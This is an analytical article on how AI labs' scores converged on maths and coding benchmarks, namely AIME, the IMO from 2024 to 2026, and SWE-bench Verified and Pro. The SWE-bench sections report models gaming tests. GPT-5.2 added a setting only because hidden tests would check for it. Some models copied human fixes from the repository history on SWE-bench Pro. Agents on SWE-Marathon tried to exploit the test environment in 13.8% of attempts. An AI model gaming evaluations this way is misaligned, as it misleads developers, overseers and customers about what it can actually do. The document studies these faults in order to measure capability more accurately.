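| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1-Zero | 77.9% | 86.7% (most common of 16 answers) |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | 79.8% | – |
| February 2025 | xAI Grok 3 | 83.9% | 93.3% |
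| February 2025 | Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 61.3% | 80.0% |

The figures for Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from R&D World, which printed two for each model without explaining the conditions. The lower number is almost certainly for one attempt and the higher for several.

The number of answers a model generates for each problem and the method of choosing among them affect scores more than most of the differences between companies do. OpenAI raised o1's score from 74% to 93% by generating 1,000 answers to each problem and picking one with a learned scoring system. By comparison, R1's lead over o1 on single attempts is 5.4 points, or fewer than two problems out of 30.

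For comparison, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o scored 9.3% with one attempt. Three companies went from around that level to at least 74% within about five months of each other.

It is harder to show that the labs converged on similar methods. OpenAI and DeepSeek both say they used large-scale reinforcement learning, but readers can't infer from a high AIME score how xAI trained Grok 3. ImageNet's fixed training set let rivals tell whether an improvement came from a better method or better data, and AIME has no such training set.

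DeepSeek had also started early. Its own researchers developed the reinforcement-learning algorithm behind R1 and published it in 2024, before OpenAI announced o1. OpenAI's result may have persuaded DeepSeek to put more into work that was already under way. Guo and colleagues add that DeepSeek's web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek's model may have unintentionally gained some ability from them. From January 2025, any lab could read DeepSeek's paper and download the model, which must have helped the method spread regardless of benchmark results.

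### What the shared test added

Even without AIME, rivals could have discovered that o1 worked. OpenAI let the public use o1-preview on the day of the announcement, and Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* reports that it was surprisingly difficult to write puzzles that o1 couldn't solve.

OpenAI used AIME to measure the improvement, plotting o1's accuracy on the exam against the computing power used in training and, separately, against the computing power used to answer. Accuracy rose smoothly in both charts, which suggested that further spending would continue to improve it. A competitor deciding whether to spend heavily on an uncertain method could therefore learn more from the charts than from a list of clever answers.

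AIME also made it easy for a lab to announce that it had caught up. DeepSeek (2024) adopted OpenAI's general approach and reported results on the same exam. It described its preview as having "o1-preview-level performance on AIME & MATH benchmarks" and published its own chart of AIME scores rising with the length of the model's reasoning.

Automatic marking is the strongest link between test and method, because it made AIME-style problems as useful for training as for testing. ImageNet's labelled photographs also served both purposes. A lab that wants a better score on a popular test of this kind already has a suitable way to train for it.

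The method looked less impressive on tasks where answers are harder to check. OpenAI asked human trainers to compare anonymous responses from o1-preview and GPT-4o. The trainers preferred o1-preview by a large margin in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not in some natural language tasks. R1-Zero scored only 24.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 87.6% for the finished R1. Labs might well have adopted this kind of training more slowly if the industry's favourite benchmark in 2024 had tested essay writing.

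None of this shows that OpenAI developed o1 because of AIME. OpenAI says it reported AIME scores because two older sets of mathematics problems, MATH and GSM8K, were saturated. The exam probably had more influence on the companies that followed, but they also had customers who wanted better programming tools, so they had reason to copy o1 anyway.

### Anthropic's different emphasis

Anthropic took a different approach in February 2025. *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* says that the company "optimized somewhat less for math and computer science competition problems" in developing its reasoning models, and shifted its focus towards tasks that better reflect how businesses use language models.

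The scores fit this description. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more than 18 points behind R1 on AIME 2024 with one attempt per problem. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing software bugs, it scored 70.3% according to R&D World, while R1 scored 49.2% according to Guo and colleagues. The software around a model affects scores on this test a good deal, so the exact gap is unreliable. The coding result still makes it more believable that the company was concentrating on something other than competition mathematics, although a company that is behind in that area has an obvious reason to say so.

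Anthropic still adopted the general approach. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could answer at once or think at length first, and Anthropic says that thinking longer improved its mathematics, physics and coding. The review *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7* called it "less of a reasoning model" than o1 or R1, though especially good at coding. So a lab could build reasoning models like its rivals and still choose which skills to emphasise.

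Anthropic still used public benchmarks. Its announcement featured charts for SWE-bench Verified and for TAU-bench, which tests agents that deal with users and software tools. Anthropic was giving less weight to one shared target and more to others. SWE-bench Verified was already a shared target, since OpenAI had released it publicly and DeepSeek had reported R1's score on it.

DeepSeek has since moved beyond checkable answers to full proofs, which R1's training had left out. In November 2025 the company released DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that anyone can download. Willison (2025) reports in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-Math-V2* that it reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, which requires such proofs. By 2026 frontier models routinely reasoned at length, and labs were applying reinforcement learning to long software and office tasks as well as exam questions.

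## The International Mathematical Olympiad, 2024 to 2026

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the most prestigious mathematics contest for pre-university students. Unlike AIME, it requires full proofs, which people have to read. AI systems went from a silver-medal score in 2024 to full marks in 2026. In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced the same score two days apart, which looks like a clear case of synchrony.

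### How the contest works

The IMO has six problems, each worth 7 points, for a maximum of 42. Contestants have 4.5 hours for the first three problems and another 4.5 hours the next day for the rest. The problems need no university mathematics, but contestants usually have to find an idea for themselves to solve them. About half the contestants win a medal, and roughly one in twelve wins gold.

The host country's coordinators agree on each mark with the contestant's team leader. According to Evan Chen, who coaches the US team and has worked as a coordinator, coordinators try the problem themselves and then write a marking scheme before they see any student's work. The first draft of one scheme took most of a day. Students often earn partial marks. On the third problem in 2026, four of the six US team members got between 1 and 4 points (IMO, 2026).

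### 2024: silver with formal proofs

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems in 2024, for 28 points. No other lab reported a comparable result.

The two systems worked in formal languages such as Lean, in which a proof is a kind of computer program. Every step must follow from definitions or results already proved, and a checker accepts or rejects the whole proof. Nobody has to judge whether the argument is convincing, but someone must check that the formal statement matches the original problem. The checker can also supply an automatic reward for reinforcement learning, as an answer key does for AIME problems.

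Formal proof had practical drawbacks. Experts had to translate the 2024 problems into formal language and then translate the proofs back, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). Google's systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others, while students had nine hours for the whole exam.

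### 2025: the same score by different routes

OpenAI announced its result on July 19, 2025, and Google followed on July 21. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that both solved five problems perfectly and scored 35. That was the minimum score for gold. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language and kept to the students' time limits.

The two companies had different graders, and OpenAI did not enter officially. Its researcher Alexander Wei said, in a statement Willison reproduces, that three former IMO medallists had marked each proof independently and then agreed on every score. OpenAI also posted the proofs online. IMO coordinators marked Google's proofs by the same criteria as the students', but Luong and Lockhart note that this review did not cover the underlying model or process. Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math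 competition* reports that the organisers could not confirm how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped.

Google also prepared for the contest more directly than OpenAI says it did. Luong and Lockhart describe a model that explores several solutions in parallel and combines them. Google trained it further with reinforcement learning on theorem-proving data and gave it access to a collection of good solutions and general hints about IMO problems. Wei credited OpenAI's result to general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computing power at the time of answering, rather than "narrow, task-specific methodology". Neither company published enough detail to check how different the methods were.

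A smaller company, Harmonic, solved the same five problems with formal proofs like AlphaProof's. The organisers had also invited OpenAI to take part in a version of the contest that used formal proofs in Lean, but according to Willison it declined. Google moved closer to OpenAI's approach when it switched from formal proofs in 2024 to ordinary language in 2025, but Harmonic's result shows that a lab could solve five problems without making that switch.

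The two natural-language models shared at least one weakness. Problem 1 is about covering a triangular array of points with lines. A person can see that removing one side of the triangle leaves a smaller triangle, and can use this to reduce the problem to a small case in about a sentence. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) found that both models needed paragraphs of algebra for that step, probably because they lack spatial intuition. But the algebra also had advantages. A participant in the online discussion *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* thought Google's proof handled one awkward case much more neatly than the obvious approach. One problem is too little evidence to establish that the models had the same strengths and weaknesses overall.

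### Why the announcements came two days apart

The IMO takes place every July, so labs that use it as a target announce their results then. The shared date can make the labs' progress look more even than it is.

Suppose Lab A's model becomes good enough for gold in September 2024 and Lab B's in June 2025. Both labs would announce gold in July 2025, so a nine-month gap would look like a few days. The annual schedule can also exaggerate a gap. If Lab B's model reached that level in August 2025, the lab would have to wait until July 2026 for new problems and would look a year behind instead of 11 months. If the model had been ready a month earlier, in July, the two labs would have looked level.

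Labs can try an old contest at any time, as DeepSeek did with the 2025 problems that November. But solutions are online by then, so a late result carries a risk of contamination that a July result doesn't.

Epoch AI points out that in May 2025 Google reported solving a problem from that year's US Olympiad, which has the same format as the IMO. Evan Chen rated that problem harder than all five that Google later solved at the IMO. Google may therefore have been close to gold two months before it could show this at the contest. OpenAI's model was unreleased and has no similar early result, so it is unknown which lab reached this level first.

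Google announced its result two days after OpenAI. Google's Demis Hassabis, whom Willison quotes, said the company waited because the IMO Board had asked labs to hold back until experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* places OpenAI's announcement right after the closing ceremony. We therefore can't infer from the dates which lab was ahead, or by how much.

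### Why both labs scored exactly 35

The choice of problems explains most of the match between the labs' scores, so the identical scores are weaker evidence that the labs were level than they seem. The table uses Chen's ratings, on which 5 is easy for an IMO problem and 50 is "brutal".

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | Problem 5 | Problem 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen's difficulty rating | 5 | 20 | 25 | 15 | 15 | 50 |
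| Points for OpenAI's model | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Points for Google's model | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

No problem had a difficulty rating between 25 and 50. If the ratings are roughly right for AI models, a model that could solve problems only up to difficulty 26 and one that could solve them up to 49 would both solve the first five problems, fail the sixth and score 35. Epoch AI found only one other year since 2000 with at least five problems rated 25 or lower.

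The students' scores also clustered. Scientific American reports that 26 contestants beat the AI models. Gold required 35 points and 67 students won it, so the other 41 must have tied with OpenAI and Google at 35. Those 41 students did not necessarily have the same mathematical ability. Willison notes that only six of the 630 contestants got full marks on problem 6, and 55 more got some points.

The scores are also hard to compare between years. AlphaProof's 28 points in 2024 included a problem rated 40, far harder than any the models solved in 2025. Epoch AI concludes that the 2025 gold medals don't show that language models had caught up with AlphaProof, because the contest had no problem of that difficulty. The models' reliability did impress Epoch AI. Each model had only one submission and no program to check it, yet produced five proofs without a logical gap.

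### The models that nobody could use

In July 2025 the public had no access to either gold-medal model, and the best released models did much worse. Tomorrow's World Today reported that researchers had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and an OpenAI model on the problems, and that none scored above 13 points.

The 13-point figure almost certainly comes from MathArena, a project that tests models on new mathematics contests before the problems can get into training data. A score of 13 points, or 31%, is consistent with *MathArena* (2025), which reports only scores below 40%, or less than 17 points, on the 2025 IMO. In Epoch AI's account of the same tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the top scorer.

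Google's best unreleased model was therefore at least 22 points ahead of its best released one. With gaps this large, two labs whose products have the same public score may have very different unreleased models, and a customer in July 2025 would have learned little about the products from the tie at 35.

Some of the gap probably came from more computation at the time of answering rather than from a better model. MathArena already had each model write 32 solutions and choose the best in a knockout tournament, which raised scores significantly. A professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, then claimed to have obtained gold-level proofs from Gemini 2.5 Pro by building software around it, with no extra training. Epoch AI cautioned that nobody had independently verified this claim but thought it fitted the other evidence.

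On August 1, Google released a version of the gold-medal model to paying subscribers. This version was faster and intended for daily use (Willison, 2025). Only a group of mathematicians received the full model.

### 2026: full marks

The 2026 contest took place in Shanghai on July 15 and 16, and the gold cutoff was 29 points. Within about a week, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu (also called RedNote) announced perfect scores. Seven of the 666 human contestants also earned perfect scores, according to The Standard.

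The organisers gave companies the problems only after the students had finished, and set a deadline for the companies' answers. Xiaohongshu said that the rules banned human help during the test and that the organisers graded the proofs. Other perfect scores come from tests that the developers or outsiders ran.

| Developer and system | Score | Who ran or graded the test |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Celia | 42 | Official submission to the IMO |
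| Xiaohongshu, dots-note-3.0 | 42 | Official submission to the IMO |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | 42 | Anthropic, with AI judges and human experts |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | Cline, with AI judges |
| Axiom Math | 42 | Deedy Das, an investor |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K3 | 42 | Deedy Das |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K3 | 35 | Cline, with AI judges |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | Cline, with AI judges |

The unofficial tests vary in quality. Anthropic had Opus 5 write four proofs for each problem and counted a proof as correct only if all three AI judges agreed. Two of the judges were Claude models, which is a reason for caution, but human experts also marked one proof per problem, chosen in advance, and gave each 7 out of 7. *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, by the coding-tool maker Cline, gave each model several attempts and kept its best score on each problem, which somewhat inflates the totals.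 Das, of the investment firm Menlo Ventures, announced his results on LinkedIn.

Kimi K3's two scores show how much the set-up can affect a result. Das reported full marks, while Cline's graders took off 3 points on problem 2 and 4 points on problem 6. This 7-point difference is larger than many of the gaps between rival companies' scores.

The gold cutoff was also lower in 2026. DeepSeek V4 Flash passed it with only three complete solutions and 9 points for partial answers. Its total of 30 points would have fallen well short in 2025.

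The perfect scores came from quite different systems. Opus 5 worked without tools or surrounding software. DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026) explains that Xiaohongshu's entry combined a branch of the company's model with custom software that repeatedly generated proofs and used tools to evaluate and improve them. The model Xiaohongshu later released did not earn the official 42 on its own. 0dev's *Huawei's Xiaoyi AI Assistant Wins Gold at IMO 2026 with Perfect Score* describes Huawei's entry as a system of agents running on Huawei's own Ascend chips. If so, companies can reach the same score without sharing a chip supplier, at least on this test.

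Google seems not to have announced a result for 2026. It had good reason to expect a strong one, since Google DeepMind (2026) had reported in February that Deep Think scored up to 90% on a set of Olympiad-level proof problems. Google may not have taken part, or may have expected little publicity from joining a tie with many others. It had already moved on to PhD-level exercises in its February report.

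### Counting labs instead of days

An annual contest can show how many labs reach a given standard each year, but not the month in which each one did, so the yearly count is more informative than the dates of their announcements. One developer reached silver level in 2024. At least three solved five problems in 2025. In 2026, systems from at least six labs earned full marks in at least one test, and models from DeepSeek and Xiaomi passed the gold cutoff in Cline's test.

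These counts aren't strictly comparable because the problems change every year and far more outsiders tested models in 2026. The known officially graded results are one gold-level score in 2025, from Google, and two perfect scores in 2026. Results from released models provide a useful check. MathArena tested several developers' products in 2025, and all scored below 17 points. A year later, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 and Claude Fable 5 scored 41 in Cline's test. Even if the marking was generous, that is a large improvement across several companies.

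Several AI systems did reach the top level within about a year. IMO results can't show whether the leaders were two weeks or ten months apart, or whether they were targeting the IMO or gaining general ability. Google did aim at the contest in 2025, but Cline says that DeepSeek V4 Flash, which reached gold level for 12 cents, had no special training for Olympiad problems.

### From contest problems to open ones

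By July 2026 the leading models were getting full marks on the IMO, so it could no longer distinguish between them. Mathematicians had doubted its relevance to research well before that. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London recalls arriving at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal and being "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there". Contest problems have known solutions and are meant to take hours, whereas a research problem can take years and may have no solution of the expected kind.

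New tests were designed to be closer to research. In February 2026 the First Proof challenge offered ten research-level problems. The organisers chose them because they were unlikely to be in training data, according to Data Party THU's *Mathematicians Declare an AI Turning Point in Mathematics*. MathArena runs ArXivMath, a monthly test with questions taken from the summaries of new research papers. On the June 2026 set, Anthropic reported 90.8% for Opus 5, against 86.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 66.0% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A monthly test can show when a lab improved much more precisely than an annual one, but ArXivMath marks only final answers, so it doesn't test the proof-writing that made the IMO interesting.

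Labs and their users also turned to problems that nobody had solved. Cline mentions solutions to many of the questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős and a result on the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about when polynomial formulas can be reversed. Someone using Anthropic's Fable model had found a counterexample to the conjecture. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

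An open problem has no exam date, so a lab can announce a solution as soon as it has one, and the timing is better evidence of when the lab became able to solve it. But once one lab publishes a solution, its rivals can read it, so they can't tie on that problem as they tied at 35 points on the Olympiad. Comparing labs then means weighing solutions to different problems without a marking scheme to score them.

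## Agentic coding on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

Labs can run a coding benchmark at any time, so their announcement dates are better evidence of progress than they are for the Olympiad, where every lab reports in July. The main shared target from August 2024 until early 2026 was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. It tests agentic coding, in which a model reads files, edits code and runs tests over many steps without a person guiding each one.

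By the usual count, the three leading labs reached 80% on SWE-bench Verified within three months of each other. OpenAI then found that many of the remaining tasks were unfair and that models had memorised some of the answers. It recommended a harder test, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation five months later.

### One bug, from report to grade

SymPy is a free Python library for algebra. A user reported that one of its functions, `kernS`, crashed when converting the text "(2*x)/(x-1)" into a formula. The error message showed that the code had used the variable `kern` before giving it a value.

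SymPy's developers fixed this bug themselves and added a test for it. The benchmark gives the model the bug report and the code as it was just before the fix. The model has to find the fault and edit the files without seeing the tests used to grade it.

Grading software then runs the developers' new test, which checks that `kernS` returns the formula 2x/(x − 1). It also runs older tests that passed before the fix, in case the model has broken something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

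OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents the `kernS` bug as a good task because the bug report describes the problem clearly and the test checks only that problem. Many of the 2,294 tasks in the original SWE-bench were worse. In one, the hidden test required the exact wording of a warning message that the developers had settled on in a discussion the model couldn't read.

OpenAI wanted a fairer version partly for safety reasons, since it used the benchmark to track how well its models could act on their own. It hired 93 Python developers to review 1,699 tasks chosen at random. Three developers rated each task for unclear instructions and unfair tests on a scale from 0 to 3, and any rating of 2 or more excluded the task. The review removed 68.3% of the tasks, leaving about 540. From these, OpenAI kept as many of the longest tasks as it could and chose the rest at random.

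SWE-bench Verified still consists mostly of small repairs. The reviewers thought an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of its 500 tasks and more than an hour for only 45. Nearly half of the 500 tasks (231) come from Django, a toolkit for building websites.

GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set and 16% on the original. The model hadn't changed, so the gain came entirely from the choice of tasks.

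### When each lab passed 50%, 70% and 80%

The table uses the companies' own results and counts months from the first lab to reach each level.

| Level | Lab | Date | Model and score | Set-up | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Google | December 11, 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 51.8% | Best of hundreds of attempts | – |
| 50% | OpenAI | December 20, 2024 | o3, 71.7% | Unreleased model | 0.3 |
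| 50% | Anthropic | February 24, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 70.3% | 489 of the 500 tasks | 2.5 |
| 70% | OpenAI | December 20, 2024 | o3, 71.7% | Unreleased model | – |
| 70% | Anthropic | February 24, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 70.3% | 489 of the 500 tasks | 2.2 |
| 70% | Google | November 18, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 76.2% | Single attempt | 10.9 |
| 80% | Anthropic | November 24, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, 80.9% | Ordinary run | – |
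| 80% | OpenAI | December 11, 2025 | GPT-5.2, 80.0% | Maximum reasoning effort | 0.6 |
| 80% | Google | February 19, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 80.6% | Single attempt | 2.9 |

Google was first to 50% but took almost 11 months longer than OpenAI to reach 70%, so the labs didn't draw steadily closer. The 17 days between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were far too short for OpenAI to have trained a model in response.

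The gaps between scores depend on the rules about set-up. *The next chapter of the Gemini era for developers* (Basu Mallick and Korevec, 2024) explains that Google's agent produced hundreds of possible fixes, then chose one using the project's existing tests and Gemini's own judgement. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* gave Claude Sonnet 4 a score of 72.7% in an ordinary run and 80.2% when the company generated several fixes and had a scoring model pick the best.

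eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Opus 4.5 Sets New Bar for Coding AI* called Opus 4.5 the first model to surpass 80%, which is true only of ordinary runs. Anyone who counts Google's 51.8% should count Anthropic's 80.2% as well. On that rule Anthropic reached 80% on May 22, 2025, nearly seven months before OpenAI and nine before Google.

The date when Anthropic passed 50% is also uncertain. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI o3 Model Is a Message From the Future* puts Anthropic's October 2024 model at 50.8%. If that run counts, all three labs had passed 50% by the end of 2024.

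Leaving out tasks probably matters less. When OpenAI released o3 in 2025, it said it had run only 477 of the 500 tasks because the others didn't work reliably on its computers. If it used the same subset in December 2024, o3 solved 342 tasks, and its score on the full set would be between 68.4% and 73.0%, depending on the 23 tasks left out. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* estimates that omitting 16 problematic tasks would change a smaller OpenAI model's score by only 0.1 points. The version of o3 that customers could use scored 69.1%, according to the coding-tool company ForgeCode, so OpenAI's early lead at 70% came from a model that nobody outside the company could buy.

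The leading models' scores differ more when the models are tested with the same set-up. In February 2026 the benchmark's creators ran current models with the same simple software and instructions. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) reports 76.8% for Opus 4.5 and 72.8% for GPT-5.2, a gap of 4 points, compared with 0.9 points in the companies' own figures. However, one set of instructions may suit some models better than others.

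The same run is good evidence of crowding. The top ten models came from seven companies, including MiniMax, Z.ai, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China, and all scored between 70.0% and 76.8%.

### What OpenAI found in February 2026

By then progress had slowed to about a point a month, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company checked whether the models or the tasks were causing the slowdown. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 tries.

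They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49, the tests required one way of writing the solution, and in 26 they checked for features that the description didn't mention. OpenAI had picked tasks that were hard for its model, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, well above the 5 to 10% that Epoch AI had estimated earlier.

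These faults make the labs' near-tie at 80% less impressive. A model that failed all 82 faulty tasks and solved every other task would score 83.6%. The labs' scores would bunch together near that ceiling even if one lab was still improving much faster than the others.

Some models passed the faulty tests by remembering the answers. One Django task has hidden tests that require a new setting called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't ask for. A good programmer could add the requested feature and still fail by giving the setting another name. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django's `edit_only` parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". It had evidently learned this from Django's public release notes, and it decided to add the setting because the hidden tests would check for it.

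A better programmer with no memory of Django's later versions would do worse on this task than a weaker one who remembered them. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If all 31 were among the 400 tasks the model passed to score 80.0%, they contributed 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the industry's gain over the previous six months.

OpenAI then looked for the same problem in its own and its rivals' models. It used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task, with up to 15 turns to draw out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce fixes or task details. Gemini 3 Flash gave the exact code change from only a task's identification number, and Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5 had the answers, so its questions could have revealed them, but OpenAI used another model to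 check for this in the worst cases.

The published examples don't show which company gained the most. But all of these projects are public, so any company that trains on public code can end up training on the answers without targeting the benchmark.

It is less clear how much memorization inflated scores overall. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) estimates which fixes a model had probably seen in training. Removing those tasks lowered the success rates of the ten leading entries by more than a fifth, in relative terms, on tasks that take an engineer one to four hours. The effect shrank from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's view that scores "increasingly" reflected exposure to the answers.

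Both findings could be right. Newer models may solve most fair tasks by skill, which makes the average effect of memory small. But after that, the next few points have to come from tasks like the one with `edit_only`, where memory helps most. The yearly estimates are also based on few tasks, since Verified has only 45 that take more than an hour.

### SWE-bench Pro and its withdrawal

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which Deng and Da (2025) of Scale AI had introduced the previous September in *SWE-Bench Pro*. Its 1,865 tasks come from 41 projects, including business software, and some would take a professional hours or days. Scale AI published 731 of the tasks and kept the rest private to limit contamination.

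The recommendation also suited OpenAI. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) had already put SWE-bench Pro in its chart and moved Verified to the text. According to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 after “code red” Google threat alert*, GPT-5.2 trailed Opus 4.5 slightly on Verified but led on Pro with 55.6%, ahead of Opus 4.5 at 52.0% and Gemini 3 Pro at 43.3%. OpenAI still had sound reasons to abandon Verified, and its audit exposed its own models as well as other labs'.

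The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. More than half of the rise came before OpenAI's recommendation, since GPT-5.2 had scored 55.6% in December 2025. Different set-ups probably account for part of the rise, because Deng and Da ran every model with the same surrounding software and the labs later used their own.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how the company audited this test as well. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one by running the code and studying how models had failed, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks to be broken. Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286 and together judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the test's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation in July 2026.

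The top score could not have come from sound tasks alone:

- 80.3% of 731 is about 587 passes.
- If 200 tasks are broken, 531 are sound.
- A model that passed all 531 would still need 587 − 531 = 56 passes on broken tasks.

With the engineers' count of 249 broken tasks, the minimum number of broken tasks passed rises to 105. Both minimums assume the model passed every sound task. A model that passed 90% of the 531 sound tasks would have needed to pass about 109 broken ones.

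A broken task can be easy to pass. Suppose a task asks for a program that accepts dates in three formats, but the test tries only one. A model that handles only that format still passes. OpenAI calls this a low-coverage test. The engineers chose it as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), and the agents' review found it in 4.1% (about 30).

Low coverage therefore explains only part of the minimum. Even if the leading model passed all 30 of the low-coverage tasks in the agents' review, it must also have passed at least 26 tasks with other faults, such as overly strict tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions called for one space while the hidden test expected two.

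A model can pass an overly strict test by guessing the developers' habits from nearby code, by remembering the original fix, or by copying it. If the project files given to the model include the history of changes made after the bug report, the model can find the human fix there and paste it in. That fix passes however strict the test is, because the developers wrote the test to match it. Epoch AI therefore deletes the later history before it runs Verified.

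Some models copied fixes on SWE-bench Pro. Artificial Analysis discovered this and removed the test from its index of coding agents in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's withdrawal. It replaced the test with DeepSWE, from the data company Datacurve. The change raised OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, running GPT-5.5, from 65 to 76 points on the index, putting it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which had 73.

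The labs knew about some of these problems while they were still advertising the scores. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic both attached notes about memorisation to SWE-bench results in their launches that spring.

### Would labs have chosen coding anyway?

Labs had good reasons to improve at coding even without a well-known benchmark, since programmers pay for coding help and a lab's own staff can use it. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it also introduced Claude Code, which it called "indispensable for our team" for work such as debugging. The company said it would study how developers used the tool and apply the lessons to future models. A lab with thousands of programmers using its product can learn privately from that use, which may guide it better than any public benchmark.

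When Google announced its 51.8% score, it too said it was turning the research into products, and it introduced Jules, an agent that fixes bugs for programmers. Nearly a year later it launched Gemini 3 with a new coding platform, Antigravity.

The timing also suggests that customer demand was the original motive. Anthropic says developers around the world had preferred its Sonnet models since June 2024, two months before OpenAI released Verified. The claim is self-promotional, and the original SWE-bench had been public since 2023. Still, a lab already popular with programmers hardly needed a new benchmark to learn that coding mattered.

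Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose quickly after August 2024, from GPT-4o's 33.2% to o3's 71.7% in four months. Labs also began training models to reason at length during this period, and OpenAI reported a sharp improvement in mathematics for o3 on the same day as its SWE-bench score. Either hard work on Verified or a better training method could have produced much the same rise.

Customer demand is also hard to separate from benchmarks, because buyers read the scores. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 corporate technology chiefs in which external benchmarks had become a routine part of choosing a model.

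Results on other coding tests can help explain why the labs' scores are close. The scores should be about equally close on any good coding test if customers were drawing all the labs towards coding in general, but closest on the famous test if the labs were fitting their models to it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) compares three models that were current in February 2026.

| Test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Highest minus lowest |
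|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.6% | 80.8% | 80.0% | 0.8 |
| SciCode (code for scientific research) | 59% | 52% | 52% | 7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (work on a command line) | 68.5% | 65.4% | 54.0% | 14.5 |

The models' scores were almost equal on Verified but far apart on the other two tests. Epoch AI found an even larger contrast when it tested two of the models itself. Opus 4.6 led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 79% to 76% on Verified, but by 33% to 9% on MirrorCode, another software test.

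Steering would produce this result, but so would the ceiling on Verified. SWE-bench Pro is more useful because scores were still far from the top. Google trailed GPT-5.2 by 12.3 points on Pro in December and by only 1.4 in February, after OpenAI had made the test a headline benchmark. Google may have been responding, but between the two Google models compared, scores rose 11.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 10.9 on Pro, so it doesn't seem to have singled out the test OpenAI was promoting.

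Those gains also show that the labs' models had learned more than the fixes for the 500 old bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Google's previous upgrade had already raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 32.6% to 54.2%, according to VentureBeat.

Customer demand is probably a better explanation than the benchmark for why every lab worked on coding. The benchmark may have had more influence on which kind of coding labs trained their models to do, because short Python repairs with ready-made tests are convenient for both training and scoring. Researchers could test this by comparing progress in Python with progress in other languages that businesses use just as much. SWE-bench has a version with 300 tasks in nine languages, but it is also public, and labs may already be targeting it.

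### The tests that followed

No single test had replaced Verified by late 2026. When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Pro, it named no successor and asked for new tests written from scratch by experienced developers.

Several newer tests involve much larger tasks. The SWE-bench team released CodeClash in November 2025 and ProgramBench, in which models write whole programs from scratch, in May 2026. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), released in June, has only 20 tasks, but each attempt uses an average of 27.2 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The best agents solved fewer than 30% of the tasks. In 13.8% of attempts, the agent tried to cheat by exploiting the test or the environment it runs in, even though the designers had looked for such loopholes.

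A hard test may not stay hard for long. In Epoch AI's results, the best score has reached 98% on MirrorCode and 83% on SWE-bench Verified. The Verified score is close to the ceiling that the benchmark's faulty tasks imply.

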